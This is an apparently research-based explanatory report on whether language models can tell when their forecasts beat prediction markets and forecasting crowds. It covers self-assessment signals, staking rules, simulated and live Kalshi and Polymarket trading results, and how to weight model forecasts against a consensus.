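The test used 4,974 resolved yes/no questions with forecast dates up to the end of 2025. Of these, 2,941 came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and 1,513 from forecasting crowds. The other 520 were about data series such as economic statistics, with outside forecasts from statistical models. About 90% of the comparisons were therefore between a language model and a human consensus.

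The language models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open models from 2024 and 2025. Each made a forecast from the question, its resolution criteria and the date, with no web search. Their knowledge ended in December 2023 or June 2024, so for some questions their information was more than a year old.

Tiwari and colleagues then showed each model its own forecast and the outside one, and asked it to "estimate the probability that your forecast will have lower squared error". They compared the answers with several other signals of where a model would beat the outside forecast. The last column of the table shows how well each signal performed when used in a statistical model that was fitted to earlier resolved questions and accounted for each question's source.

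| Signal | AUC on its own | AUC after learning from past results |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence (range over the four models) | 0.463 to 0.501 | 0.533 to 0.572 |
| How decisive the forecast was | 0.552 | 0.562 |
| Size of the disagreement | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Answer to the direct question | 0.594 | 0.611 |
| Past results, combining the available signals | – | 0.681 |

Verbal confidence alone was useless for predicting when a model would beat the crowd. gpt-oss-120b expressed slightly more confidence on the questions it lost to the crowd, which would make sense if it tended to be confident where the crowd was also accurate.

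Asking the model directly did better, but it beat the size of the disagreement by only 0.005. This means the model's answers would correctly order about five more of every thousand pairs of one win and one loss. With learning from past results, the difference was 0.003. Tiwari and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure. The prompt also contained both forecasts, so a model could do about this well by looking only at the gap between them.

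In a second analysis, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the signals could identify the questions where combining the models with the outside forecast helped most. They ranked the questions by each signal, measured the average reduction in squared error among the top-ranked questions, and averaged the results over every possible cut-off. A random ranking scored 0.0025, verbal confidence 0.0029, the direct question 0.0037 and past results 0.0050. The upper limit, which they call an oracle, was 0.0064.

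The direct question therefore got about a third of the way from a random ranking to the upper limit, and past results got about two-thirds. The direct question did better here than on AUC, since it clearly beat verbal confidence. But the comparison leaves out the size of the disagreement, so it does not show that asking the model was worthwhile.

### A chance of winning is not an expected gain

The wording of the question may explain part of the poor result. If a model gives an event a 55% chance and the market gives it 70%, the model beats the market only if the event does not happen. The model's own forecast puts the chance of that at 45%, so a consistent model should answer that it will probably lose.

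The same model should still expect its forecast to be better than the market's. With the margins from the Federal Reserve example, its squared error should be lower than the market's by an average of 0.45 × 0.1875 − 0.55 × 0.1125 = 0.0225.

A shorter derivation gives the same number. If an event has probability *p*, a forecast of *x* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, so if the model forecasts *f* and the market forecasts *g*, the model's expected gain is (*g* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)². For a model with full confidence in its own forecast, *p* = *f*, so the expected gain is (*g* − *f*)², which here is 0.15², or 0.0225.

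| Market | Model | Chance that the model wins, if the model is right | Expected gain, if the model is right | Chance that the model wins, if the market is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 45% | 0.0225 | 30% |
| 70% | 85% | 85% | 0.0225 | 70% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 0.0004 | 95% |
| 95% | 65% | 35% | 0.0900 | 5% |

Suppose a user follows the model only when its stated chance of beating the market is above 50%. The user will follow it when its forecast is 97% and the market's is 95%, where the choice makes almost no difference, but ignore it when its forecast is 65% against the same 95%, where the model would help most if it were right.

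This also makes AUC a less reliable guide than it seems. For example, a market might always be 90% sure of one outcome and be right 90% of the time. If a model's forecasts are a little further from 50% than the market's on half of the questions and a little closer on the other half, it will beat the market on 90% of the first half and 10% of the second. Ranking the questions by the direction of the model's move then gives an AUC of 0.90, even though the market's probabilities are exactly right and following the model on any question only adds error. If the model moves further from 50% on just a tenth of the questions, the AUC is still about 0.74.

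Both figures are higher than anything in the test, even though the markets and crowds in the test were at least as decisive on average as this imaginary one. The direct question reached only 0.594. The models may not have calculated the chance of winning that their own forecasts implied, or they may have calculated it correctly from poor forecasts. For example, a model that forecasts 30% when the market is at 90% will give itself a 70% chance of winning and usually lose. Comparing each answer with the one implied by the model's own forecast would show which happened.

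Asking for the expected gain would put the emphasis on the questions that matter, but a model that fully believes its forecast would never answer that the crowd is better. Its consistent answer is (*g* − *f*)², which is never negative. Sorting questions by this answer gives the same order as sorting them by the size of the disagreement. A model's answer can add information beyond the two forecasts only if the crowd's forecast changes what the model believes.

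### What a model should do when it sees the price

Suppose the model at 55% learns that the market is at 70% and revises its estimate to 66% in response. It should now give its original forecast a 34% chance of beating the market. The expected gain from using that forecast instead of the market's is 0.04² − 0.11², or −0.0105, so the model has a reason to say that the market was better. It would have reason to prefer its original forecast only if its revised estimate were below 62.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

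The revised forecast of 66% has an expected gain of 0.0016 over the market's 70%. If the model had no useful information of its own, it should have moved all the way to 70%. The gap that remains after a model has taken the crowd into account is therefore a form of comparative self-assessment, obtained without asking the model whether it will win. A model that can identify where it has an edge will stay far from the price on those questions and move close to it on the rest.

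*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives examples of both situations. In one question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. A model should have inferred from such an extreme price that traders had better data, perhaps from sales tracking. Another question was whether a new release's average review score would be above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after release and the models' forecasts rose sharply, while the market stayed below 50%. A model that had just read the scores had a good reason not to follow the market.

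A model can also have reason to distrust the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes contracts on January rainfall in Dallas in which traders gave rainfall a better chance of exceeding a higher total than a lower one, which is impossible. A model given the prices identified the inconsistency and gave them less weight. This is a single case, selected because the model did well, but it illustrates the kind of knowledge about other people's mistakes that a model needs to compare its judgment with theirs.

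The small open models did not use the outside forecast this well. When Tiwari and colleagues included it in the prompt, the models' average disagreement with it fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points and their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the gain from mixing the models' forecasts with the outside one, called the combination value, fell by 53%.

The fall in combination value means that the models' remaining disagreements with the crowd were less informative than before. If the models had shrunk every disagreement by the same proportion, the value would have stayed the same, because a user could compensate by giving the disagreements more weight. If the models had known where they had an edge, they would have given way mostly where they were wrong, and the value would have risen. Instead, they gave up useful disagreements along with useless ones.

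Newer models have also forecast more accurately when given the market price, but they have not shown that they can identify when to ignore it. Starting in September 2026, Tao and colleagues saved the results of four search services every two days for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the outcomes were known, they had models forecast from the saved pages, with market prices removed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released that September, had a Brier score 0.028 worse than the market's.

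In another run, Gemini saw the market price and could also place simulated bets. Its forecasts were about half as far from the price as they had been without it, and almost always on the same side. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

A fixed rule did about as well. When Tao and colleagues averaged the market price with the mean forecast of four models, including Gemini, the result was only 0.006 behind the market. Gemini's choice of when to defer to the market was apparently no better than averaging every time. The comparison is not exact, because the four-model mean was slightly more accurate than Gemini alone and the betting run used different instructions. But it suggests that Gemini was cautious in general and did not identify which disagreements to keep.

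The cause of the models' errors helps explain this. Tao and colleagues had an AI judge, given the outcomes, examine the forecasts that trailed the market by more than 0.1. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models lacked as to information they had misread. A model can't discover a missing fact by checking its own reasoning. The best sign that a fact is missing may be a market price far from the model's forecast, but a model that relies on its own reasoning would estimate its edge to be largest there.

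More elaborate systems have produced similar results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that starts from the market price, searches for evidence and updates a written summary of its beliefs at each step. Including the price substantially improved its forecasts on market questions. On 200 of these questions, it scored 83.8 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 81.5 for a forecaster that only used the price. The difference was not statistically significant and came entirely from one of the two rounds of questions. In the other round, the two scores were almost identical.

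*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested the narrower question of whether models could tell which way a forecast should move after news. Adding the current human forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve their performance. The researchers found this surprising because human forecasters rely heavily on such reference points.

### Asking for a stake

A model might reveal more if it had to risk something on its answer. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this with an invented currency. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted which answers would be right. In one condition, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other, they started with a million coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, winning or losing their stake.

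| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Betting raised overall accuracy only from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main result was that predictions with larger stakes were more accurate, so the size of the stake indicated how likely a prediction was to be right, which a plain yes or no did not. Todasco describes the work as a small pilot and warns against firm conclusions.

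The stakes may have contained less information about individual questions than the table suggests, because a large stake could just mean that the bet was on a strong model. The predictors had a short description of each of the six models. Four of them were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Someone who ignored the questions and always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the actual predictors.

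Stakes also depended on how many coins the predictors had. In the first of four rounds, they had at most a million coins to spread over 150 bets, or under 7,000 per bet on average. By the start of the last round, they had 4.3 million on average. Accuracy also rose, from 75% to 87%, because the predictors saw the results after each round. Larger bets would therefore have been more accurate on average even if the predictors had bet the same amount on everything within each round.

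The pilot did not compare stakes with stated probabilities, so it can't show that betting works better than asking for a percentage. It also had no human consensus to beat. A bet at even odds rewards a model for spotting likely winners, much as the direct question does. Rewarding a model for knowing more than the crowd requires odds set by the crowd, so the model has to bet against a market price.

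Stakes from different forecasters are also hard to compare. *MarketBench* (2026) had six models estimate their chance of completing each of 93 programming tasks, then calculated what each should bid for the work. The models' success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. A buyer who trusted these estimates would have favoured the most overconfident model. A user comparing a model's stake with a human expert's would have the same problem unless they knew how each usually bets.

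### Asking about kinds of question

A model might find it easier to judge its performance on a whole category than on a single question. Someone could ask which subjects it forecasts well and use the answer to decide when to consult it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can describe themselves at this level. They asked 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured accuracy by academic subject.

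| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's accuracy across subjects |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model, about itself, choosing between two subjects | 0.29 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
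| Other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

A model given only a description of each subject could barely tell which ones it was good at. Asking it to choose between two subjects worked better, and so did showing it the questions. But asking about AI in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself, and the other models' answers about themselves were an even better guide to the model's strengths. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than smaller models' on the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar compared the two.

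*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found the same lack of inside knowledge on single questions. After training on records of right and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's mistakes better than Llama itself did. How well a model predicted mistakes depended more on how strong it was than on whether the answers were its own.

This is less discouraging for comparisons with a crowd. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects was specific to one model, because models are mostly less accurate on the same subjects. If this also holds for forecasting, a model wouldn't need information about its own particular strengths. It could use what people have written about where AI systems beat human forecasters or, better, a published table of results. But neither source can distinguish between questions within a category, and both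 go out of date as models improve.

The wording of the question also matters. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher accuracy for themselves than for AI in general, so a user deciding what kinds of question to delegate might do better asking about "a capable AI system" than about "you". *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with other self-ratings on individual questions. A model's rating of the effort required predicted its mistakes better than its confidence did on questions about procedures (AUC 0.77 versus 0.68), but worse on factual questions (0.68 versus 0.83). Neither study compared models with people, so the best way to ask a model whether it will beat the crowd is unknown.

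### Asking what the crowd will say

Economists and psychologists have a way to find people who know better than the majority without asking them whether they do. In the *surprisingly popular* method, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, everyone answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The selected answer is the one that is more common than people predicted, even if it is not the most common.

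The usual example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say "yes" and assume that almost everyone will agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect most others to say "yes". Suppose 65% of people say "yes", but the average prediction was that 75% would. Then "no" got 35% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the method picks "no".

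The people who say no know both the right answer and the mistake others will make, which is the kind of knowledge a model would need to beat a crowd. Those who say yes don't realize there is anything to disagree about.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, argue that the method does not help when the voters are language models. They prove that in their setting the right answer's expected lead is at least as large under a simple majority vote as under the method. They attribute this to models sharing fewer of the systematic biases that the method corrects in people. The main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which excludes shared misconceptions, the problem the method was designed to correct. Ai and colleagues say they can extend the result to cases without that assumption. But they estimate what others will say from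 how often the models' answers agree, without ever asking a model, so their result does not show whether a model can predict a human crowd.

Two other studies have adapted the idea to a single model. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) looked for answers that were surprisingly likely according to a model's own probabilities. This raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but it made no difference or did harm on some questions. The models were GPT-2 and Llama 2, both now very old. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a related scoring rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as a training reward to make models less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. That rule also scores each respondent on an answer and a prediction of other people's answers.

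The same pair of questions could help with forecasts. Before showing a model the market price, a user could ask it for its own probability and its guess at the price. Suppose it gives 55% and guesses that the market is at 70%. If the market is at 70%, the model has probably accounted for the main reasons for the price and still reached a different forecast. If it instead guessed 54% and the market is at 70%, the traders probably have information that the model lacks. The model's forecast is 15 points below the price in both cases, but it deserves more trust in the first.

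This would give a user a signal that the direct question did not, one that does not simply follow from the two forecasts. It would not be foolproof, because a model can understand the crowd's reasons and still be wrong to reject them. Nobody seems to have tried this test on current models. The saved search results in *ForecastGym* would suit it, because they leave out the market prices and nearly all the questions have known outcomes.

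## Do models' bets against the market show that they know their edge?

A forecaster that bets against a market price is claiming that the consensus is wrong, and the size of the bet indicates how wrong. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still expect a profit, so profit alone doesn't show that a model knows where its judgment is better than the market's.

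### How a less accurate forecaster can make money

Gu and colleagues derive how much to bet for each way of scoring forecasts. Under the Brier score, if the market price of an outcome is *q* and the forecaster's probability is *p*, the proper stake on that outcome is 2(*p* − *q*) contracts. A negative stake means betting against the outcome.

If the event's true probability is *t*, each contract gains *t* − *q* on average, so the expected profit is 2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*). Multiplying this out gives:

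expected profit = (*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)² + (*p* − *q*)²

The first two terms together are the *score gap*, the amount by which the forecaster's expected Brier score beats the market's. The last term is the *divergence*, the squared disagreement between forecaster and market, which is never negative. Trading costs then reduce the total, because a large order pushes the price up as it fills and exchanges charge fees. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for trading agents, Kalshi's fee for accepting someone else's offer is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A buyer at that price profits on average only if the true chance is above 51.75%.

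In the paper's example, the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only ten. But the forecaster buys 0.8 contracts at 50 cents each, and each is worth 60 cents on average, so the expected profit is 8 cents. The table shows what happens with the same price and forecast when the true chance varies. (Betting on the "no" side as well, as the paper does, doubles every figure.)

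| True chance | Score gap | Divergence | Expected profit before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.16 | −$0.04 |
| 60% | −0.08 | 0.16 | $0.08 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 | $0.24 |

The forecaster only has to be on the right side of the price to make money, but to be more accurate than the market it also has to avoid overshooting. Here, that requires a true chance above 70%. Claude seems to have overshot on near-certain markets in *TimeSeek*.

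Over many questions, these stakes make money before costs if and only if moving the market price some fixed fraction of the way towards the model's forecasts would reduce the price's error. Profit that is not due to luck is therefore evidence of combination value, but not of replacement advantage.

A loss doesn't prove worse judgment either. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. A market gives them 10%, 89% and 1%, and a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the better expected Brier score. If the forecaster bets only on the first candidate, where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents. The Brier rule would also have it bet against the second candidate, which would more than make up the expected loss.

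### Simulated bets by 18 systems

Gu and colleagues applied their rule to 94,453 past forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket. The forecasts came from 18 systems built on 14 models, some used with more than one prompt. The simulation used the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell, but assumed that the bets would not move those prices. One of the researchers, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI can trade profitably.

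The table splits each system's return into the part from the score gap and the part from divergence.

| System | Brier score improvement over the market | Return on bets | From score gap | From divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +11.7 | +27.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +12.3 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% | −15.4 | +32.2 |
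| GPT-5.5 (prompt C) | −0.0056 | +7.3% | −15.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 | −0.2% | −65.0 | +64.8 |

The first three systems are the only ones in the paper's main table that were significantly more accurate than the market. The appendix adds two more, Gemini 3.1 Pro with another prompt and Claude Sonnet 5. If all 18 systems had only matched the market, we would expect fewer than one such result by chance. This is a notable success because most ForecastBench entries could not beat the market price, but the leads are small. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's lead runs from 0.0003 to 0.0067.

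Like the forecaster in the example, GPT-5.5 with prompt B was less accurate than the market, but its simulated bets made a profit (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 33.3%). If the market price is moved a fixed fraction of the way towards a system's forecasts, the best fraction is the system's return divided by twice its divergence. This is about a quarter for GPT-5.5, almost nine-tenths for Claude Fable 5, and zero for GPT-5.4. A user could have profited from GPT-5.5's disagreements with the market but should not have adopted its probabilities.

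A formula, not the model, calculated each stake from the forecast and the market price, so a bet contained no information beyond the model's disagreement with the market. Gu and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the same budget. With equal bets on every market, the three leading systems would have earned only 2% to 9%. With the largest bets on the smallest disagreements, they would have roughly broken even or lost up to 5%. Most of their profit therefore came from betting more where they disagreed more.

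All five systems that beat the market gained clearly from scaling their bets this way, but only one of the 13 others did. The size of a disagreement therefore seems to indicate an edge mainly in models that are more accurate than the market.

Betting more on larger disagreements with the market can greatly increase a poor forecaster's losses. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 58 Polymarket trades using forecasts with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, while stakes proportional to the disagreement lost 55.5%. The replay gained 15.9% when the researchers removed trades with old prices, low confidence or too few other traders and used a more cautious staking formula. With so few trades, this is weak evidence that the filters work.

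### Win rates as disagreement grows

In a separate analysis of 12 mostly older systems, Gu and colleagues measured how often a model's side of the bet won as its disagreement with the market grew, and sorted the systems into three groups.

| Group | Forecasts within 15 points of the price | Win rate at larger disagreements | Brier score improvement over the market | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
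| Conservative (Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6) | 91% | Roughly flat | +0.001 | +15.8% |
| Brittle (seven systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 80% | Falls from over 50% to under 30% | −0.054 | −8.6% |
| Dispersed (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1) | 64% | Declines more gradually | −0.120 | −7.2% |

The win rates cover disagreements of up to 50 points. The returns use the staking formula that worked best for each group, so they are somewhat inflated.

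A brittle model is least reliable when its forecast is furthest from the market price. The conservative models seldom moved far from the price, but when they did, their side won about as often as it did in small disagreements. This is closer to what we would expect from a model that knows its edge.

As in *TimeSeek*, though, bets can be useful even if their win rate is low. A model can disagree with the market by 80 points only if the side it favours costs 20 cents or less, so even a good model's win rate may fall as its disagreements grow.

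When the conservative models differed from the market price by 70 to 90 points, they won only 10.5% of their bets but made a return of 198%, because the bets were so cheap. On the Dallas rainfall contract, for example, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance of more than two inches of rain when the market gave 98%, so a bet on "no" cost 5 cents and paid a dollar. Even the brittle models made a return of 192% on disagreements of more than 90 points.

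These returns depend on very few wins. Above 90 points, the conservative models won 2.9% of around 200 bets, or about six. The evidence that their win rate stays flat is also limited, since only about 200 of their roughly 13,000 forecasts differed from the price by 25 to 50 points.

### Two trades and a month of live trading

Gu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with real money. The model could see the market's data before forecasting, so its bets were based on forecasts that still differed from the price.

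One market asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25, 2026. In eight forecasts, Gemini put the chance at about 77%, in line with the market. On April 22 it cut its estimate to 31%, while "yes" still cost 66 cents. Gemini pointed out that a widely reported order on mental health treatments had been signed on April 18, a day before the period began, and wrote that traders were probably "conflating the April 18 signing with this week's news cycle". The president signed no orders that week, and Gemini made $19.23 on a position that had cost at most $15.21.

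The other trade was about whether official data for April 1 would put the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve above 415 million barrels. The reserve had held steady at 415.44 million, but in March the Department of Energy announced an emergency release of 172 million barrels. Gemini initially bet that the level would be below 415 million. It reversed on March 30 after working out that the weekly report gives the level as of 7 a.m. on Friday, and that the department had awarded the first contracts for the release only that Friday. It bought 81 "yes" shares at 12 cents each. The next day's report showed 415.44 million barrels, and Gemini sold the shares at 87 cents. Its net profit, including the earlier bets, was $45.65.

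In both cases, Gemini had a specific reason to think other traders were wrong, which is the kind of knowledge comparative self-assessment requires. Both reasons came from reading carefully what each contract counted, so Gemini did not need to be better than the traders at predicting presidents or oil policy. But Gemini had first agreed with the traders in both markets, and Gu and colleagues picked these two trades after both had succeeded.

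The main live trial ran for 26 days in April and May 2026, after the petroleum trade. Gemini's $200 grew to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Gu and colleagues calculated that 72 of the 80 percentage points came from the score gap and only eight from divergence, which suggests that Gemini was more accurate than the market on the questions where it bet most.

The trial was small, however. Gemini traded in 129 markets, and its return falls to 24% without its three best and three worst trades. Gu and colleagues also had it stop trading three hours before an event resolved and avoid kinds of question on which models tend to do poorly, such as whether a politician will say a particular word. So the researchers made some of the judgments about where Gemini had an edge. They present the trial as a test of whether the strategy can still work under real trading conditions, and say it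 cannot establish a reliable advantage.

### When models choose their own bets

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave models more freedom and got much worse results. Starting on January 12, 2026, six models each had $10,000 to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. They could search the web and chose which bets to make within a fixed list of market series. They also chose how much to stake, up to 15% of their account in any one market.

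| Model | Return | Win rate on bets held until the market resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% |

Each of the six models would have done better by not betting. A model that knew it had no edge would not have bet, but together they made 2,916 trades.

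Weather accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's resolved bets, and win rates on those bets ranged from 15.8% to 53.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with a meaningful number of resolved bets in most other categories. It won 53.3% of its 15 political bets, compared with 37.8% of its weather bets. GLM-4.7 lost all seven of its financial bets. These samples are too small to show that a model has an edge in one subject. Win rates also do not account for the price of each bet, and Grok 4.20 lost a fifth of its money despite having the highest win rate.

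A model that adds to a bet is expressing more confidence in it. Some models won more than 80% of the positions they had added to, and others less than 40%. The models with high win rates may have known when they had an edge, or they may have added to positions after the price had risen. Such positions win more often because the market already favours that side.

Some of the losses reflect the cost of trading rather than bad forecasts. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought a position and later sold it could lose money even if the market hadn't moved. The models sold 51% to 83% of their positions before the markets resolved, usually at an average loss.

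A model's bets may also not match its beliefs. For example, it might give an event a 60% chance but turn down a bet that would be profitable at that probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that such inconsistencies are much less common in the most capable models. The size of a weaker model's bet may therefore be a poor guide to how far its estimate is from the market's.

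From February 9 the same models could also trade on Polymarket, where they chose from all the markets on the exchange. They lost only 1.1% on average, but this is weak evidence that they could find markets where they had an edge, because they traded much less there and one model didn't trade at all. Zhang and colleagues compare the Polymarket loss with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same month. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, because the average loss over all 57 days was 24.0%, and the models had already lost 13.8% by February 14.

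Gemini 3 Pro gained 80% in Gu and colleagues' trial and lost 30% in *Prediction Arena*. The two tests differed in their dates, markets and amounts of money. In Gu and colleagues' trial, a formula set the size of each bet and researchers excluded some kinds of question. A model's trading profit may therefore depend as much on these choices, and on luck, as on whether it knows when it is right.

### Reports of large profits

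The largest profit claims come from people with something to sell. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he met the founder of a forecasting startup who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but offers no audited accounts.

Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, tells the first story differently. Agarwal, who led an investment in Preseen, writes that its co-founder Theo Summer turned $35 into about $1.9 million "before any of this was a company". Both accounts are unverified anecdotes, and together they leave it unclear how much of the profit came from an AI's judgment and how much from Summer's. Even if the profit were verified, we couldn't tell from it how much was due to the model's skill in forecasting and how much to a person's skill in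 choosing when to use it.

The number of people who tried also matters. If market prices are fair, any betting strategy has at most about a 1 in 54,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.9 million. If a million people took that gamble, at most about 18 would succeed by luck on average. Few people bet so aggressively, so luck is not the obvious explanation. But we are much more likely to hear about founders who made millions than about people who lost $35.

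*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates how selection can favour bad forecasters. A hidden coin toss determines whether every flip in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads or a two-thirds chance of tails. One forecaster always gives heads two-thirds, another always gives it one-third, and a third always gives it 50%. The third has the best score on average, but one of the other two almost always comes first, because the hidden toss happens to make its probability right for the whole series.

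Traders can get lucky in the same way when many of their bets depend on one event. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who used Polymarket's prices to bet against Kalshi's in 2024 would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential race but lost money on the governors' races.

With enough trades, researchers can estimate how many winners were skilled. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separated Polymarket accounts' profits from predicting whether an event would happen from their profits from predicting when. Of the 13,241 accounts with enough bets on timing, 7.8% made a statistically significant profit. About 5% would have done so by luck alone, and the paper estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts were skilled at predicting timing. It found almost none that were skilled at predicting whether events would happen.

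The paper also checked whether the winners kept winning. Of the accounts that stood out for timing in the first half of the data, 22.5% had significant profits in the second half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. This is good evidence that some traders had lasting skill, though most of the early winners did not have significant profits later.

That skill may not be in forecasting. Among accounts with more timing bets, the successful ones posted their own offers for 62% of their trading volume, compared with 36% for the others. A trader who posts offers can profit from the gap between buying and selling prices without knowing more about the event than other traders. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite other research that found both a similar advantage and a small group of persistently skilled traders whose activity is associated with more accurate prices later. An AI system could likewise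 profit from posting offers or from forecasting well, and we couldn't tell which from its account balance alone.

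## Can a record of past results do better than self-report?

If a model and the crowd have both forecast enough of the same questions, anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can calculate how often the model beat the crowd, so there is no need to ask the model where it does. In the direct test on small open models, a statistical model fitted to such a record predicted the language models' wins better than their own answers did. The same record shows how far to move the crowd's forecast towards the model's, which is usually more useful than knowing which of the two will win.

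### How much weight a model deserves

Tiwari and colleagues derive the best weight from two averages. Suppose the model's forecast is *f*, the consensus is *g* and the outcome is *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The disagreement is *d* = *f* − *g*, and the consensus's error is *e* = *g* − *y*. If a user moves the consensus a fraction *w* of the way towards the model, the new forecast is *g* + *wd* and its error is *e* + *wd*. Writing E[ ] for an average over questions, the Brier score of the new forecast is:

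E[(*e* + *wd*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2*w*E[*de*] + *w*²E[*d*²]

The first term on the right is the consensus's own Brier score. The sum is lowest when:

*w* = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²]

At that weight the score improves by the combination value:

combination value = E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]

If the model tends to be below the consensus when the consensus is too high, and above it when the consensus is too low, E[*de*] is negative and the best weight is positive. If E[*de*] is zero, the best weight is zero, however large the disagreements are. If E[*de*] is positive, the model tends to differ from the consensus in the wrong direction, and the best weight is negative, which means moving away from the model's forecast.

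Suppose E[*d*²] is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points, and E[*de*] is −0.004. The best weight is 0.1, which improves the Brier score by 0.0004. Using the model's forecast alone means setting *w* to 1, which makes the score worse by 0.04 − 0.008, or 0.032. The replacement advantage is therefore −0.032, although a small weight on the model's forecast still improves the score. Any weight above 0.2 makes the score worse than using the consensus alone.

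The replacement advantage also equals E[*d*²] × (2*w* − 1), where *w* is the best weight. So a model is more accurate than the consensus exactly when its best weight is above one half.

If a model is more useful in some places than others, giving it the same weight everywhere loses part of the benefit. Suppose half of the questions come from a quiet market where the best weight is 0.2, half come from a busy one where it is zero, and E[*d*²] is 0.04 in both. The best single weight is 0.1, which gains 0.0004 on average, compared with 0.0008 from using the best weight in each market.

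### Learning the weights from resolved questions

In practice, users have to estimate these averages from past questions. Tiwari and colleagues tested one method by replaying their 4,974 questions in date order. For each new question, the method could use only earlier questions whose outcomes were known by that date. Until it had 150 such questions, it returned the outside forecast unchanged.

The method then used five forecasts for each past question, one from the outside source and one from each of the four models. It found the weights, adding up to one, that would have given the lowest squared error, with a small penalty on extreme weights. About a fifth of the weights were negative. A model can have a negative weight even if its forecasts aren't backwards, because subtracting some of its forecast can cancel a mistake it shares with another model.

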